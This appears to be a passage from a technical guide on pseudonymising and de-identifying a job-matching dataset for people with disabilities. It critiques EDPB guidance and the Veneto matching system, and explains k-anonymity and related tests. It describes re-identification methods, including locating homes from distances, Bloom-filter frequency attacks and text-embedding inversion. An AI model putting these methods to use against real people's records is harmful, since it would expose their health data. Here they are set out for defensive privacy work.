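The centre should replace the secret key after a leak, when a custodian leaves, or when the algorithm becomes weak. The EDPB recommends planning this so that nobody has to go back to the original data. To avoid that, the centre can apply a second keyed function to the old pseudonyms, p₂ = HMAC(K₂, p₁). A thief who holds the old key can compute p₁ but not p₂. This protects only the copies that the centre converts, so a forgotten feature table with the old codes stays exposed. The privacy researcher Olejnik lists poorly managed keys and tables among the common failures of pseudonymisation.

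The matching service has to reverse the pseudonym routinely, because the case manager needs to know whose ranking it is. Under Recital 29 GDPR, the controller should name the people authorised to do this. At the centre, the model would rank the 250 employers for code 48213 and send the list to a small program that the custodians control. That program would look up the name, check that the case manager asking for the list is responsible for Anna, log the request, and display the ranking under her name. The case manager's screen should not show the code. Otherwise, somebody will eventually write to the data team that "48213, Anna Conti, has a strange result", and the team will know who 48213 is.

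The data team can send messages the same way when it notices a problem. In the EDPB's example of a medical advice app, quality controllers who find dangerous advice pass the pseudonym and a message to the operating division, which contacts the user. The centre's data team could do the same if a warehouse job ranked first for somebody who cannot lift more than 10 kg.

### Linking records across centres

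Suppose a neighbouring centre holds a record of one of Anna's earlier placements, and the two centres want to train on the combined history without exchanging names. They can give her the same pseudonym by both applying HMAC with a shared key to her tax code. According to the EDPB, Germany's regional cancer registries used shared secrets to build a national pool of data, storing records under their own pseudonyms and transmitting them under common ones. But the EDPB generally advises against this method. A thief has more places to steal the key from, replacing it takes more coordination, and each centre can identify people in the other's records.

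The centres can use a trusted service provider instead. Each centre sends the provider only tax codes, numbered in an arbitrary order. The provider computes pseudonyms with its own key and returns them with the numbers. Each centre then attaches the pseudonyms to its records and deletes the numbers. The provider never sees skills or work limits, but it does receive a list of people registered at a centre for job seekers with disabilities, and that list is itself health data.

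The EDPB describes a variant that avoids this disclosure. The centres first compute p₁ = HMAC(K₁, m) with a key that they share but the provider doesn't have. The provider then computes p₂ = HMAC(K₂, p₁) with its own key, and the centres use p₂ for the linked data. The provider cannot compute p₁ for a known tax code without K₁, and a centre cannot compute p₂ without K₂. Reversing the result requires both keys, so the arrangement fails if one centre and the provider collude.

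The centres can do without a provider by using private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that finds the entries two lists share. In one version, the first centre picks a secret number a and the second picks a secret number b. For each tax code x on its list, the first centre computes h(x)ᵃ and the second computes h(x)ᵇ, where h is a hash into a group of numbers in which nobody can feasibly recover the exponent. They exchange the results, and each raises what it receives to its own secret power. Since (h(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (h(x)ᵇ)ᵃ, a tax code on both lists ends up as the same value, and the other entries look like random numbers.

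None of these methods stops a participant from adding tax codes that don't belong on its list. A staff member who adds a local politician's tax code could learn whether that person is on the other centre's register. Logs, audits and caps on list size reduce this risk but don't remove it.

Exact matching also requires exact identifiers, because a single wrong character changes the whole pseudonym. The centres should convert tax codes to capitals, remove spaces and verify the check letter before computing the pseudonyms. If two organisations share no identification number, they have to match on names and birth dates, which contain spelling mistakes.

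Rainer Schnell and colleagues proposed Bloom filters in 2009 for matching pseudonymized names despite spelling errors. The software splits a name into overlapping pairs of letters, so that "conti" becomes _c, co, on, nt, ti and i_. Several keyed hash functions map each pair to positions in a long row of zeros, and the software changes those zeros to ones. Similar names share many pairs, so their rows have many ones in the same positions. The usual measure of similarity is the Dice coefficient, 2c/(a + b), where a and b are the numbers of pairs in the two names and c is the number they share. "Conti" and the misspelling "contti" score 12/13, or 0.92, while "conti" and "rossi" score 2/12, or 0.17. Counting ones in the rows instead of letter pairs gives approximately the same results.

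An attacker can exploit the same similarity without the key. Rossi is among Italy's most common surnames, so one of the most frequent patterns in a large encoded list is probably Rossi. The positions set to one in that pattern are those that can belong to the pairs ro, os, ss and si. By comparing it with other frequent patterns, the attacker can narrow down the positions of each pair and then read even rare names. Mehmet Kuzu and colleagues demonstrated a name-frequency attack in 2011, and later researchers recovered letter pairs by looking for positions that tend to be set together. Encoding several fields in one filter or adding random errors makes such attacks harder, though the errors also make matching less accurate. Italian centres that hold tax codes have little reason to take this risk.

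### Two mistakes in training

A data team that loads the whole feature table into a training program may leave the pseudonym in as a feature. The model can then learn that rows with 48213 tend to have bad outcomes and predict more of them for Anna, whatever the job. This pattern doesn't help it make predictions for new candidates. If the centre numbered people in sequence, the problem is worse because the number also reflects when they registered. People who registered years ago have had more time for a placement to fail, so the model might score them lower just for having a low number. The team should keep the pseudonym in a separate column that the training program doesn't use as an input.

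The other mistake is to split one person's rows between training and test data. If the team randomly assigns 80% of the 500,000 rows to training and tests the model on the rest, about 200 of Anna's 250 rows go into training and 50 into the test. In practice, every candidate appears on both sides. Anna's combination of skills, limits and time out of work can identify her to the model even without the code. The test then partly measures how well the model recognises people it has already seen, so the model will do worse on new candidates than it did in the test.

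The team should split by pseudonym instead, with 1,600 candidates (400,000 rows) for training and the other 400 (100,000 rows) for testing. This works only if each person has exactly one code. If the custodians changed the key between two yearly extracts without converting the older extract, Anna counts as two people, and her rows may end up in both sets. If they give every row a new code, they have to mark each row as training or test before handing it over.

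### Criticism of the guidelines

Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*, calls the draft a step in the right direction but finds its definitions confusing. The EDPB defines a direct identifier essentially as something that distinguishes one person from all others in a given context. The code 48213 does that, so pseudonymised data would always be directly identifying, which the EDPB clearly doesn't mean. Stalla-Bourdillon would separate two properties. A value is distinguishing if it belongs to only one person, and available if an attacker could have access to it. The tax code is both, while 48213 is distinguishing but not available within the domain. This seems a clear improvement, and it also explains the problem with a plain hash, which looks as meaningless as 48213 but is available to anybody who can compute the tax code.

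She also points out that the EDPB cites none of the Court's main judgments on identifiability, although she thinks its approach is compatible with them. Lexgo's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on pseudonymisation* also criticises this omission. She further argues that when results flow back from the coded data to the original data, one should assess the organisation that codes the data and the recipient together. In the matching service, the ranking returns to Anna's file every time, so a vendor that runs the system could hardly claim that its copy is unrelated to her.

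Practitioners mostly want to know how to apply the test. Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB advises on pseudonymisation for GDPR compliance* (2025) finds that the EDPB's draft guidelines leave open how organisations should assess whether their pseudonymisation is effective. A controller must consider outside information that it can reasonably expect to be available, such as social media posts. Anna's public professional profile surely counts. A profile that only her contacts can see, or a file that a data broker sells for €500, is harder to classify, and the EDPB gives no threshold. Stalla-Bourdillon also asks for a method of evaluating the risk.

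IAB Europe (2025), which represents the online advertising industry, argues that the EDPB sets too high a standard and appears to confuse pseudonymisation with anonymisation. The objection has some merit, because the EDPB wants controllers to confirm that the risk of attribution within the domain is insignificant, and the Court used the same word in Breyer for the risk of identification when data are not personal. The two standards still cover different people, since the domain excludes the custodians and anyone else the controller chooses to leave out. For the centre's data team, the high standard seems right. If the team could name half the candidates from their municipality and birth year, replacing the tax code would have done little to protect them.

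For an independent institute, the SRB ruling brings the standards for pseudonymised and anonymous data close together. If the institute has at most an insignificant chance of attributing record 48213 to Anna, the record may also be anonymous in its hands. TMF (2025), a German association for medical research, had already argued that pseudonymisation can remove the link between part of a dataset and a person, though it expected this to be rare. The final guidelines will have to explain how well-pseudonymised data still differs from anonymous data for such a recipient.

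## Deriving features without carrying identity along

After the custodians replace Anna Conti's tax code with 48213, the rest of her row may still identify her. The data team computes features from those remaining values, and some features reveal far more of the original data than others. A set of distances can reveal a home address, and an average can reveal one person's outcome. The matching system from Veneto is a useful example because its developers published the design, code and test results.

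### The matching system from Veneto

Kuznetsov and colleagues developed the system with staff of the public employment centre in Villafranca di Verona, who spent 30 to 60 minutes matching each candidate by hand. The software scores each candidate against each company, and employment specialists advised on the weights. Compatibility makes up 35% of the score, distance 25%, the candidate's attitude 20%, and the company's record on inclusion 15%. The attitude figure rates a candidate's readiness for work, so a fifth of Anna's score would probably depend on a staff member's opinion of her.

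For the distance, the system sends addresses to Nominatim, a search service for OpenStreetMap, which returns coordinates. It then applies the haversine formula, which gives the distance over the Earth's curved surface:

d = 2R · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) )

Here R is the Earth's radius, φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. To assess compatibility, the system compares the text of a candidate's exclusions (tasks the candidate cannot do) with the company's description, weighting the words and ignoring common Italian ones. It also sorts experience, education and time out of work into categories.

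The developers present a limit on geocoding requests and the cache of coordinates as privacy controls. Both reduce traffic, but every new candidate's address still goes to the service once. Sending these requests to the public server would also conflict with the *Nominatim Usage Policy (aka Geocoding Policy)*, in which the OpenStreetMap Foundation asks users not to submit personal data and discourages bulk geocoding. The policy doesn't apply to a centre's own installation of Nominatim. A centre that geocodes by municipality can avoid the problem by looking up the coordinates of all of Veneto's roughly 560 municipalities once, since that list doesn't depend on who is registered.

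Nobody has yet shown how well the system works on real job seekers. The developers trained and scored all seven of its models on synthetic pairs. *Privacy-preserving federated learning for multi-regional disability employment matching* (Kuznetsov, Melchiori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on training models across several centres without pooling their records, describes how they made the pairs. They combined 1,000 candidates with 500 companies to get 500,000 pairs, and gave each pair a compatibility value that weighted skills at 40%, attitude at 30%, proximity at 20% and features of the company at 10%. A pair with 0.7 for skills, 0.8 for attitude, 0.75 for proximity and 1 for the company would reach 0.77. Pairs above 0.6 could receive the label "match", with a probability that rose with the value.

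The follow-up describes the 1,000 candidates' records as authentic in its account of the data, but describes the individual profiles as synthetic in its discussion of limitations. This matters for privacy because features computed from authentic records would still describe real people. The 2025 paper states that the developers used no job seeker's personal data.

The best model, LightGBM, reached an F1 score of 0.901, but it learned from features that also went into the formula for the labels. The score therefore partly measures how well the model reconstructed the formula, as Kuznetsov and colleagues acknowledge. When they varied the 0.6 threshold by 0.1 in either direction, F1 fell by only 0.02 to 0.03, but the labels in that check still came from the same formula.

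The share of matches in the data also inflates the score. The follow-up reports a share of 17%, but its other figures imply about 78%. LightGBM had a recall of 0.9989, a precision of 0.8207 and an accuracy of 0.8286. If p is the share of pairs labelled as matches, the model missed 0.0011p of all pairs and wrongly accepted 0.9989p × (0.1793/0.8207), or 0.2182p. These errors must add up to 1 − 0.8286 = 0.1714, so p is about 0.78. The size of the training set supports this estimate. The developers balanced the two labels by adding artificial examples of the rarer one, which increased the training set from 400,000 pairs to 625,208. Each label then had 312,604 pairs, so the more common label made up 78% of the original 400,000.

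Because 78% of the pairs are matches, a program that always answers "match" would have an F1 score of 0.88. LightGBM behaved much like this. Judging by its figures, it labelled about 95% of all pairs as matches, or some 475 of the 500 companies for an average candidate. The ROC-AUC is more informative for a case manager who reads a ranked list. It is the probability that the model scores a random match above a random non-match, and guessing gives 0.5. The seven models scored between 0.695 and 0.724.

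Staff at the centre tried the software in demonstrations and compared its suggestions with their own, but the published gains in placements, such as a rise from 35% to 45%, are projections. The privacy claims have even less support. The 2025 paper describes immediate screening of raw records, derived attributes that expose no identifiers, encryption and access logs, but it reports tests only of speed and accuracy, not of these controls. The developers could easily have run one such test by adding fifty invented surnames to the raw records and searching every later file for them.

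### What each transformation leaves behind

The usual transformations differ a great deal in how much of Anna's record survives them:

| Raw field | Feature | What identity remains |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | Age band, 35 to 44 | About 440 of the 2,000 candidates share the band |
| Home address | Distance to each employer | The address, if the distances are exact |
| Date her last job ended | Months out of work | The month she left, for anyone who knows the date of the extract |
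| Skill, "bookkeeping" | Category code, such as 17 | The skill, for anyone who has the code list |
| Municipality | Average outcome of its candidates | One person's outcome, if the category has one member |
| Case note | Word weights | Any name or rare word that has its own column |
| Case note | Embedding | Often the wording |

An interval can reveal a date to anyone who knows when the table was extracted. If the centre extracts it in December 2026, 14 months out of work means that Anna's last job ended around October 2025, which a former colleague will remember. A count in days would give the exact date. The band of 12 to 24 months narrows it only to a one-year period.

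Age bands can reveal roughly when someone was born if the team repeats an extract under the same codes. If candidate 48213 is in the band 35 to 44 one year and 45 to 54 the next, she turned 45 in between, and her birth year is known to within a year. Bands based on birth year, such as 1980 to 1989, avoid this because they never change.

Replacing a category with a number hides nothing by itself, since the team needs the code list to interpret its own model. In *Fair Job*, Vladimirova, Diemert and Pavone (2024) released data from a five-month job-advertising campaign after hiding the feature names and applying a random projection, which replaces each column with a random mixture of the original ones. They consider it practically impossible to recover the original features. However, identical rows stay identical after the projection, and unique rows generally stay unique. An attacker who knew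 the original values for enough people in the table, and which rows were theirs, could work out the mixture with simple algebra. That risk may be reasonable for a public benchmark, but the method suits an employment service badly, because no case manager could tell Anna which facts lowered an employer in her ranking.

### Finding a home from distances

Suppose three employers are at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10) on a map grid measured in kilometres, and Anna's rows give her distances to them as 5, 8.06 and 6.71 km. If her home is at (x, y), then:

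x² + y² = 5² = 25

(x − 10)² + y² = 8.06² ≈ 65

x² + (y − 10)² = 6.71² ≈ 45

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 20x − 100 = −40, so x = 3. Subtracting the third from the first leaves 20y − 100 = −20, so y = 4. Her home is at (3, 4), and using the rounded distances without adjustment gives a location only about two metres away.

Now suppose the team releases the distances in 5 km bands. All three distances fall between 5 and 10 km, so her home could be anywhere in an area of about 23 km², which might cover most of a municipality. With three employers, this is good protection.

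The centre has 250 employers, though. If two homes are r km apart, their distances to an employer differ by 2r/π on average, or about 0.64r, when employers lie in all directions. With bands of width w, the two homes therefore fall in different bands for a share of roughly 2r/(πw) of the N employers. The probability that they agree on every band is about e^(−2Nr/(πw)). Adding this up over all possible positions of the second home gives the average area in which Anna's home could still be:

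A ≈ π³w² / (2N²)

| Distances released | Area with 3 employers | Average area with 250 employers |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 1 km | 0.8 km² | 250 m² |
| In bands of 5 km | 23 km² | 6,200 m² |
| In bands of 10 km | 44 km² | 25,000 m² |

Bands of 5 km narrow her home down to a plot about 80 metres on each side, which in a small town may contain only a few houses. The bands would have to be over 60 km wide to leave an average area of 1 km², which would make the feature useless.

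Adding random noise to each distance has the same weakness, because the errors average out. If each of the 250 distances has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 km, an attacker can still estimate each of her coordinates with a standard deviation of about 180 metres. Repeated releases make the estimates more accurate. Cassa, Wieland and Mandl (2008), in *Re-identification of home addresses from spatial locations anonymized by Gaussian skew*, blurred the same set of addresses several times and averaged the results, and the estimates got rapidly closer to the true homes as the number of copies grew.

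Cryptography doesn't solve this either, because the calculated distances themselves can reveal locations. Schnell, Klingwort and Farrow (2021), in *Locational privacy-preserving distance computations with intersecting sets of randomly labeled grid points*, study a method that replaces coordinates with sets of hash values and estimates distances from them. A data team could use it without seeing an address. But the method still outputs distances, and 250 of them, though approximate, would allow much the same reconstruction. *Privacy-Oriented Technique for COVID-19 Contact Tracing (PROTECT) Using Homomorphic Encryption* raises this objection to an earlier design that computed distances on encrypted locations. PROTECT checks only whether two people are in the same or neighbouring squares of a grid.

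The simplest remedy is to measure every distance from the centre of the municipality. All residents then have the same 250 distances, so even exact figures reveal only their municipality, which is already in the screened record. The average home in a municipality of 30 km² is about 2 km from the centre.

Grouping distances into 5-km bands should reduce match quality only slightly. If the distance part of the Veneto score, which has a weight of 25%, falls linearly from 1 at the candidate's door to 0 at 40 km, an employer 5 km away adds 0.219 to Anna's total and one 8.06 km away adds 0.200. Both fall in the same 5-km band, so banding removes this difference of 0.019. A gap of 0.055 in compatibility, which has a weight of 35%, would outweigh it. An error of 2 km changes the total by 0.0125.

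For some candidates those kilometres decide whether a job is possible at all, and a weighted score hides this. A candidate might be able to walk to one workplace but need two buses to reach another. The centre can check travel times after the model has run, so the data team never needs the addresses or the exact times. The program that turns 48213 back into a name could also look up her address, compute exact travel times to the twenty best employers and show them to her case manager, who is already allowed to see the address.

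### Rare words, small categories and embeddings

Word weights are meant to highlight unusual words, so they tend to highlight surnames. The common method, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by ln(N/n), where N is the number of texts and n the number that contain the word. For a word that occurs in 1,500 of 2,000 case notes, the logarithm is ln(1.33), or 0.29. For a surname that occurs in one note, it is ln(2,000), or 7.6, about 26 times as much. If screening misses the surname of a candidate called Zanforlin, the feature table gains a column headed *zanforlin* with a single large value in it. Anna's surname stands out less, because the software lower-cases it to *conti* and counts it together with the Italian word for "accounts", which appears in notes on other bookkeepers.

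The list of columns also leaks personal data, even without the rows. The software has to save this list, its vocabulary, with the model to process new notes. Anyone who opens the saved vocabulary and finds *zanforlin* learns that somebody with that name probably has dealings with a centre for people with disabilities.

The usual protection is a minimum count, so that the software ignores any word found in fewer than, say, ten notes. For years, scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, kept the ignored words anyway. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-5206* (2024), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, versions up to 1.4.1.post1 stored every word of the training texts in the saved object. A team that set a minimum count to remove rare surnames would therefore have saved a list of them. Version 1.5.0 fixed the flaw. The Veneto follow-up lists version 1.3.0, which did no harm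 with synthetic notes but would matter with real ones. The centre can avoid the problem in any version by writing the vocabulary in advance from its skills catalogue and its list of work limits.

The Veneto system reduces the text to one similarity figure per company, which is better than thousands of word columns. But with 500 companies, each candidate has 500 figures, and an attacker who holds the vocabulary and the companies' descriptions can use them to test guesses. The attacker computes the figures for a phrase such as "no work at heights", compares them with the candidate's row, and repeats this with other phrases.

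An average over a category with few members can reveal an individual's outcome. In target encoding, for example, a team replaces the code for each municipality with the share of past placements there that lasted a year. If only one candidate from a municipality has ever had a placement, the column contains that person's outcome as a 0 or 1. This also harms the model, because the training inputs then include the answer, and the model gives too much weight to a column that will be far less reliable for new candidates.

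Teams often smooth such averages by mixing in the overall rate. Suppose the overall rate is 0.6 and counts as much as 20 people. A group of one then gets (20 × 0.6 + 0)/21 = 0.571 if the placement failed and (20 × 0.6 + 1)/21 = 0.619 if it succeeded. Anyone who knows the formula can tell the two apart, so smoothing improves the model but doesn't protect the person. Larger groups can also reveal a person's outcome when the averages are updated. If ten people average 0.6 in one extract and eleven average 0.545 in the next, the newcomer's placement failed, since 6/11 is 0.545.

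The same problem can affect people who are not in the table. The Veneto follow-up gives each company a retention rate. Under Law 68, an employer with 15 to 35 staff generally has to hire one person with a disability. If a centre calculated retention only for staff hired under the quota, a small company's rate would often be 0% or 100% and would describe one identifiable employee.

Embeddings are the third source of leaks, though until recently many developers thought they were safe. An embedding is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so matching systems use embeddings to compare CVs with job descriptions. A human reader can't interpret the numbers.

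Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested how much of a text an attacker can recover from its embedding. For each of three embedding models, they trained one network to guess the text and a second to correct the guess. After each correction, the program embeds the new guess and compares the result with the original embedding, for up to five rounds. They trained the networks on about 8.8 million web passages and tested them on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. A line from a case note such as "Sclerosi multipla, non può stare in piedi per più di un'ora" (multiple sclerosis, cannot stand for more than an hour) is about that long.

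| Text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General prompts | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased general prompts | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The percentages are the shares of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. For OpenAI's model, the attack recovered nearly half of the health-related prompts word for word. Training the attack's two networks took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, which is well within the means of a company or a determined criminal.

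These figures don't transfer directly to case notes. The health-related texts were English prompts that people had written for a chatbot, selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "hospital", and many may follow stock patterns that a network can predict. Elaasar and Lopes ran no control without the embedding, so nobody knows how much of the success came from such predictions. They also didn't count how many names or diagnoses were recovered. But exact recovery is a strict measure. A reconstruction with "multiple sclerosis" right and the word order wrong counts as a failure in the table, but would be a serious disclosure for Anna. Longer notes should be harder to recover in full, but many teams split them into sentences before embedding them, which gives the attacker short texts again.

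*Embedding Inference Attack (2026)* compares the published attacks on text embeddings and finds that all of them require either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Access to a commercial model is easy to get, since anyone can pay to query it. One of the attacks, Zero2Text, needs no leaked pairs and no training. A language model proposes sentences, the attacker queries the victim's embedding model with them, and the attack keeps the sentences whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding.

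Adding noise to embeddings is the standard defence. *Denoising-Aware Inversion (2026)* describes an attack that learns to remove the noise, using only noisy embeddings, and then reconstructs the text. This is to be expected, because noise mild enough to leave the embeddings useful for matching also leaves much of the meaning in place. The centre should therefore treat an embedding of a case note as a copy of the note, with the same access rules and deletion date. It can embed entries from its skills catalogue freely, since inverting one reveals only the name of a skill, such as "bookkeeping".

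### Rules for the feature table

The data team should compute features only from screened records. If it needs something that screening removed, such as an exact address, the people already allowed to see it should do the calculation and pass on the result after checking what it reveals. To test for leaks, the centre can add fifty invented candidates with distinctive names, phone numbers and streets to the raw files, run the whole pipeline, and search the feature table, the vocabulary and the logs for those details. The Veneto developers could have used planted surnames in the same way. Any match proves a leak. The test can miss leaks, but it takes little effort and the centre can repeat it after every software update.

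Minimum counts should apply to distinct people rather than rows or notes. Anna alone accounts for 250 rows of the feature table, so a check that requires at least ten rows per category could approve a category that contains only her. Similarly, a ten-note minimum would approve a word that occurs in twelve notes about one candidate.

If only four candidates need a sign-language interpreter, the ten-person minimum removes that column, and the model will rank employers for them as if they had no such need. These candidates are the most likely to get a bad match. The centre should keep the rare need in the original file and let the case manager's program filter the finished ranking by it.

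Each feature also needs a record of its origin, often called lineage. For Anna's row it might look like this:

| Feature | Computed from | Rule | Health data even outside this register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth decade, 1980 to 1989 | Birth year | At least ten people per value | No |
| Distance to employer | Municipality, employer's address | Measured from the municipality's centre | No |
| Out of work 12 to 24 months | Whole months | Fixed bands | No |
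| Eligible for quota hiring | Disability percentage | Yes or no | Yes |
| Cannot stand for more than an hour | Form completed from the case note | At least ten people with "yes" | Yes |
| Workplace suits her limits | Work limits, employer's description | Yes or no for each employer | Yes |

The record should also name the version of the code and the date of the screened extract. If a reviewer discovers that the screening software missed names in one office's notes, the team can then find and recompute every feature that came from those notes. If Anna has a wrong work limit in her file corrected, the team can see that the error affected two columns and 250 rows. Without a lineage record, somebody has to trace the features by reading the code, which won't show any that were computed by hand.

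Intermediate files are easy to forget. They include the table as it stood before banding, the saved vocabulary, the embeddings, and any extract that a developer made to look for a bug. They also include the store of geocoded addresses, where employers' coordinates are mostly public and can stay, but candidates' coordinates show where people with disabilities live. The team can delete the intermediate files once it has checked the feature table, because it can recompute them as long as the centre keeps the screened records and the code. After deletion, the team can no longer immediately trace an odd value back through each step, so keeping the files for a few weeks may be more realistic than deleting them straight away. The team should set the deletion date in advance, because otherwise the files will stay.

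A team that follows all these rules still holds health data, because a feature such as "cannot stand for more than an hour" reveals something about a person's health even without a name. Birth decade is also health data here, since everyone on the register has a disability. The centre needs an Article 9 exception for every column as long as someone who holds the table can work out whom a row describes. Whether anyone can do that depends on the combination of values in the whole row.

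## Testing whether a feature table still identifies people

Before the centre gives anyone its feature table, it can test whether the combined values in a record still point to one candidate. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation contain three criteria for this: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. They go back to a 2014 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor, which called the first one "No Singling Out", according to McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*. A controller can safely treat a table that meets all three as anonymous. If the table fails one, the controller has to investigate further but may still find that the data are anonymous.

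### The three criteria

A table meets No Record Isolation if it contains no combination of values that is unique to one person. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the EDPB's example of a table that fails. It has five patient records that give sex, date of birth, postcode and an autoimmune diagnosis, and every combination occurs only once. A record means everything in the data that is known to relate to the same person, even if it covers several rows. Candidate 48213's record is therefore all 250 of her rows, and a program that searches for duplicates row by row would test rows instead of records.

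Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) explains that a table fails the No Linkage test if somebody can match one of its records, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset. In the EDPB's example, a board-game shop strips the names from its purchase records and compares them with a public website where customers list the games they own. If the purchases match the lists, the shop's data fail. Anna Conti's public professional profile is the equivalent of that website in her case. Small errors in the data don't reliably prevent a match. Opinion-survey answers without demographic details would probably pass, because nobody has recorded them anywhere else.

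No Inference is the hardest criterion to apply. A table fails if somebody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from it. A conclusion is specific if it is about one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data in the table, and could not come from general knowledge or data about the general population. Suppose a bank learns from old, anonymised loan records that people with certain attributes often default, and applies this to a new applicant. The conclusion affects the applicant but doesn't violate the criterion, because the applicant was never in the data.

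Totals and averages can also reveal information about one person. In another of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes its engineers' combined annual salary, which is €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that a team of five of them earns €480,000 in total. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

To check whether a conclusion relies on a person's data, the EDPB suggests producing the table twice, once without that person's record. Suppose 300 of the centre's 500 past placements lasted a year, and Anna's did not. The success rate is 60% with her record and 60.1% without it, so someone who sees the rate learns almost nothing about her. In a municipality with two past placements, one of them hers, removing her record moves the rate from 50% to 100%. Someone who knows the other person kept their job can work out that Anna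 lost hers.

### Who might do it, and what follows from a failure

A controller can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the simplified approach, it ignores differences between the people who might hold the data and considers whether anyone could, in theory, re-identify somebody. Under the contextual approach, it examines what each likely holder could do in practice. The simplified approach sometimes leads a controller to treat anonymous data as personal. Failing it doesn't prove that the controller holds personal data, because it isn't a separate legal standard. The contextual approach can lead a controller to treat personal data as anonymous if it overlooks something a holder knows. The EDPB therefore recommends safety margins, and suggests starting with the simplified approach and turning to the contextual one if a problem appears.

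The EDPB illustrates the contextual approach with a research institute whose table gives patients' sex, year of birth, shortened postcode and diagnosis. Someone who knows the first three facts about a patient, and knows that the patient is in the table, may be able to work out the diagnosis. The institute lists who might obtain the table, including its own staff, people who receive it by mistake, hackers and public authorities. It concludes that none of them would know whose records the table contains.

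This reasoning would be weaker for the centre, because its table covers everyone on the register. A neighbour who has seen Anna go in can be fairly sure her record is in the table. If the centre released a random sample of 400 candidates instead, the neighbour would know only that she had a one-in-five chance of being included.

If a table fails No Record Isolation, the controller has to check whether the unique records let anyone single out a person. PPC Land describes a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions, where nearly every set of answers is unique. Nothing in the answers leads back to a particular cinema-goer, so the data can still be anonymous. If a table fails No Linkage, the controller checks whether the matched data identify somebody directly. If they don't, it applies the three criteria again to the combined data.

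If a table fails the No Inference test, it is harder for the controller to argue that the table is anonymous, because the inference already concerns an identifiable person. The controller can still show that nobody likely to hold the table has the other information needed to make that inference. In the salary example, only people with access to the internal report could work out the sixth engineer's pay.

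### Counting combinations

Suppose the centre prepares a version of the table for a research institute, with one row per candidate. Outsiders might know a candidate's details in five of the columns: sex (2 values), birth decade (5), type of disability (6), municipality (10, if the centre merges its twenty in pairs) and education level (4). These allow 2 × 5 × 6 × 10 × 4 = 2,400 combinations for 2,000 people. If each candidate were equally likely to have any combination, the probability that nobody else shared Anna's would be (1 − 1/2,400)¹⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.43.

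| Columns outsiders might know | Combinations | Average people per combination | Expected number of unique people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 2,400 | 0.8 | 870 |
| Three zones instead of ten municipalities | 720 | 2.8 | 124 |
| Three zones, no education level | 180 | 11.1 | Fewer than 1 |

The table's 180 combinations hold an average of 11 candidates each, but real candidates are not spread evenly. Suppose 45% of the 2,000 candidates are women, 7% were born in the 2000s, 5% have a visual impairment and 15% live in the mountain zone. If these traits are independent, the expected number of candidates with all four is 2,000 × 0.45 × 0.07 × 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.47. If any candidates have all four, there is a nearly 80% chance that only one does. By the same calculation, if 55% are men, 30% were born in the 1970s, 40% have a motor disability and 55% live in the main town, about 73 candidates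 share those traits. The centre therefore has to look at the smallest group, because the average of 11 doesn't protect a woman who is alone in hers.

Replacing municipalities with zones achieves nothing if the table still contains distances from the centre of each municipality, because those distances reveal the municipality. The team would have to remeasure the distances from the centre of each zone.

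If the table also includes four bands for time out of work, a yes or no for standing, and twenty skill categories, the 180 combinations become 28,800, and about 1,870 of the 2,000 candidates are unique. A table detailed enough to train a useful matching model will therefore almost always fail No Record Isolation. Whether it is anonymous then depends on which of the table's values an outsider could know.

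### What k-anonymity and l-diversity miss

A table is k-anonymous if each record shares its combination of quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others, so the largest possible k is the size of the smallest group. If that is 1, at least one person is unique. The centre can raise k by merging categories, for instance visual and hearing impairments into "sensory", or by leaving out people in small groups. Leaving them out protects them, but the institute then learns nothing about candidates with rare disabilities.

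The result depends on which columns the centre counts as quasi-identifiers, as the jump from 180 combinations to 28,800 shows. It also applies to only one table at a time. If the centre releases one version with zones and another with education levels, a reader who can match rows between them may be able to form smaller groups than either version contains.

k-anonymity also doesn't prevent disclosure when everyone in a group has the same sensitive value. Suppose Anna is one of eleven women in her zone who were born in the 1980s and have a motor disability, and all eleven rows say "cannot stand for more than an hour". Her neighbour can't tell which row is hers, but doesn't need to.

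l-diversity deals with this by requiring each group to contain at least l well-represented values of the sensitive attribute. Much depends on what "well-represented" means. If it means only that l different values occur, a group with ten people who cannot stand for an hour and one who can has l = 2, and the neighbour is still 91% sure about Anna. A stricter version uses entropy, which measures how evenly the values are spread:

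l = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the group with value i. For shares of 10/11 and 1/11, l is only 1.36, so the group fails a requirement of 2. This version still treats any two different values as equally different. If some members of a group cannot stand for long, others cannot climb stairs and the rest cannot walk far, the group may have l = 3, yet every row reveals trouble with mobility.

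t-closeness adds a comparison with the whole table. The distribution of the sensitive attribute in each group must lie within a distance t of its distribution among everyone. For a yes/no column, the usual distance is the difference between the two shares. If 20% of all candidates cannot stand for an hour, the distance for Anna's group is 0.91 − 0.20 = 0.71.

### An automated pipeline and its cost

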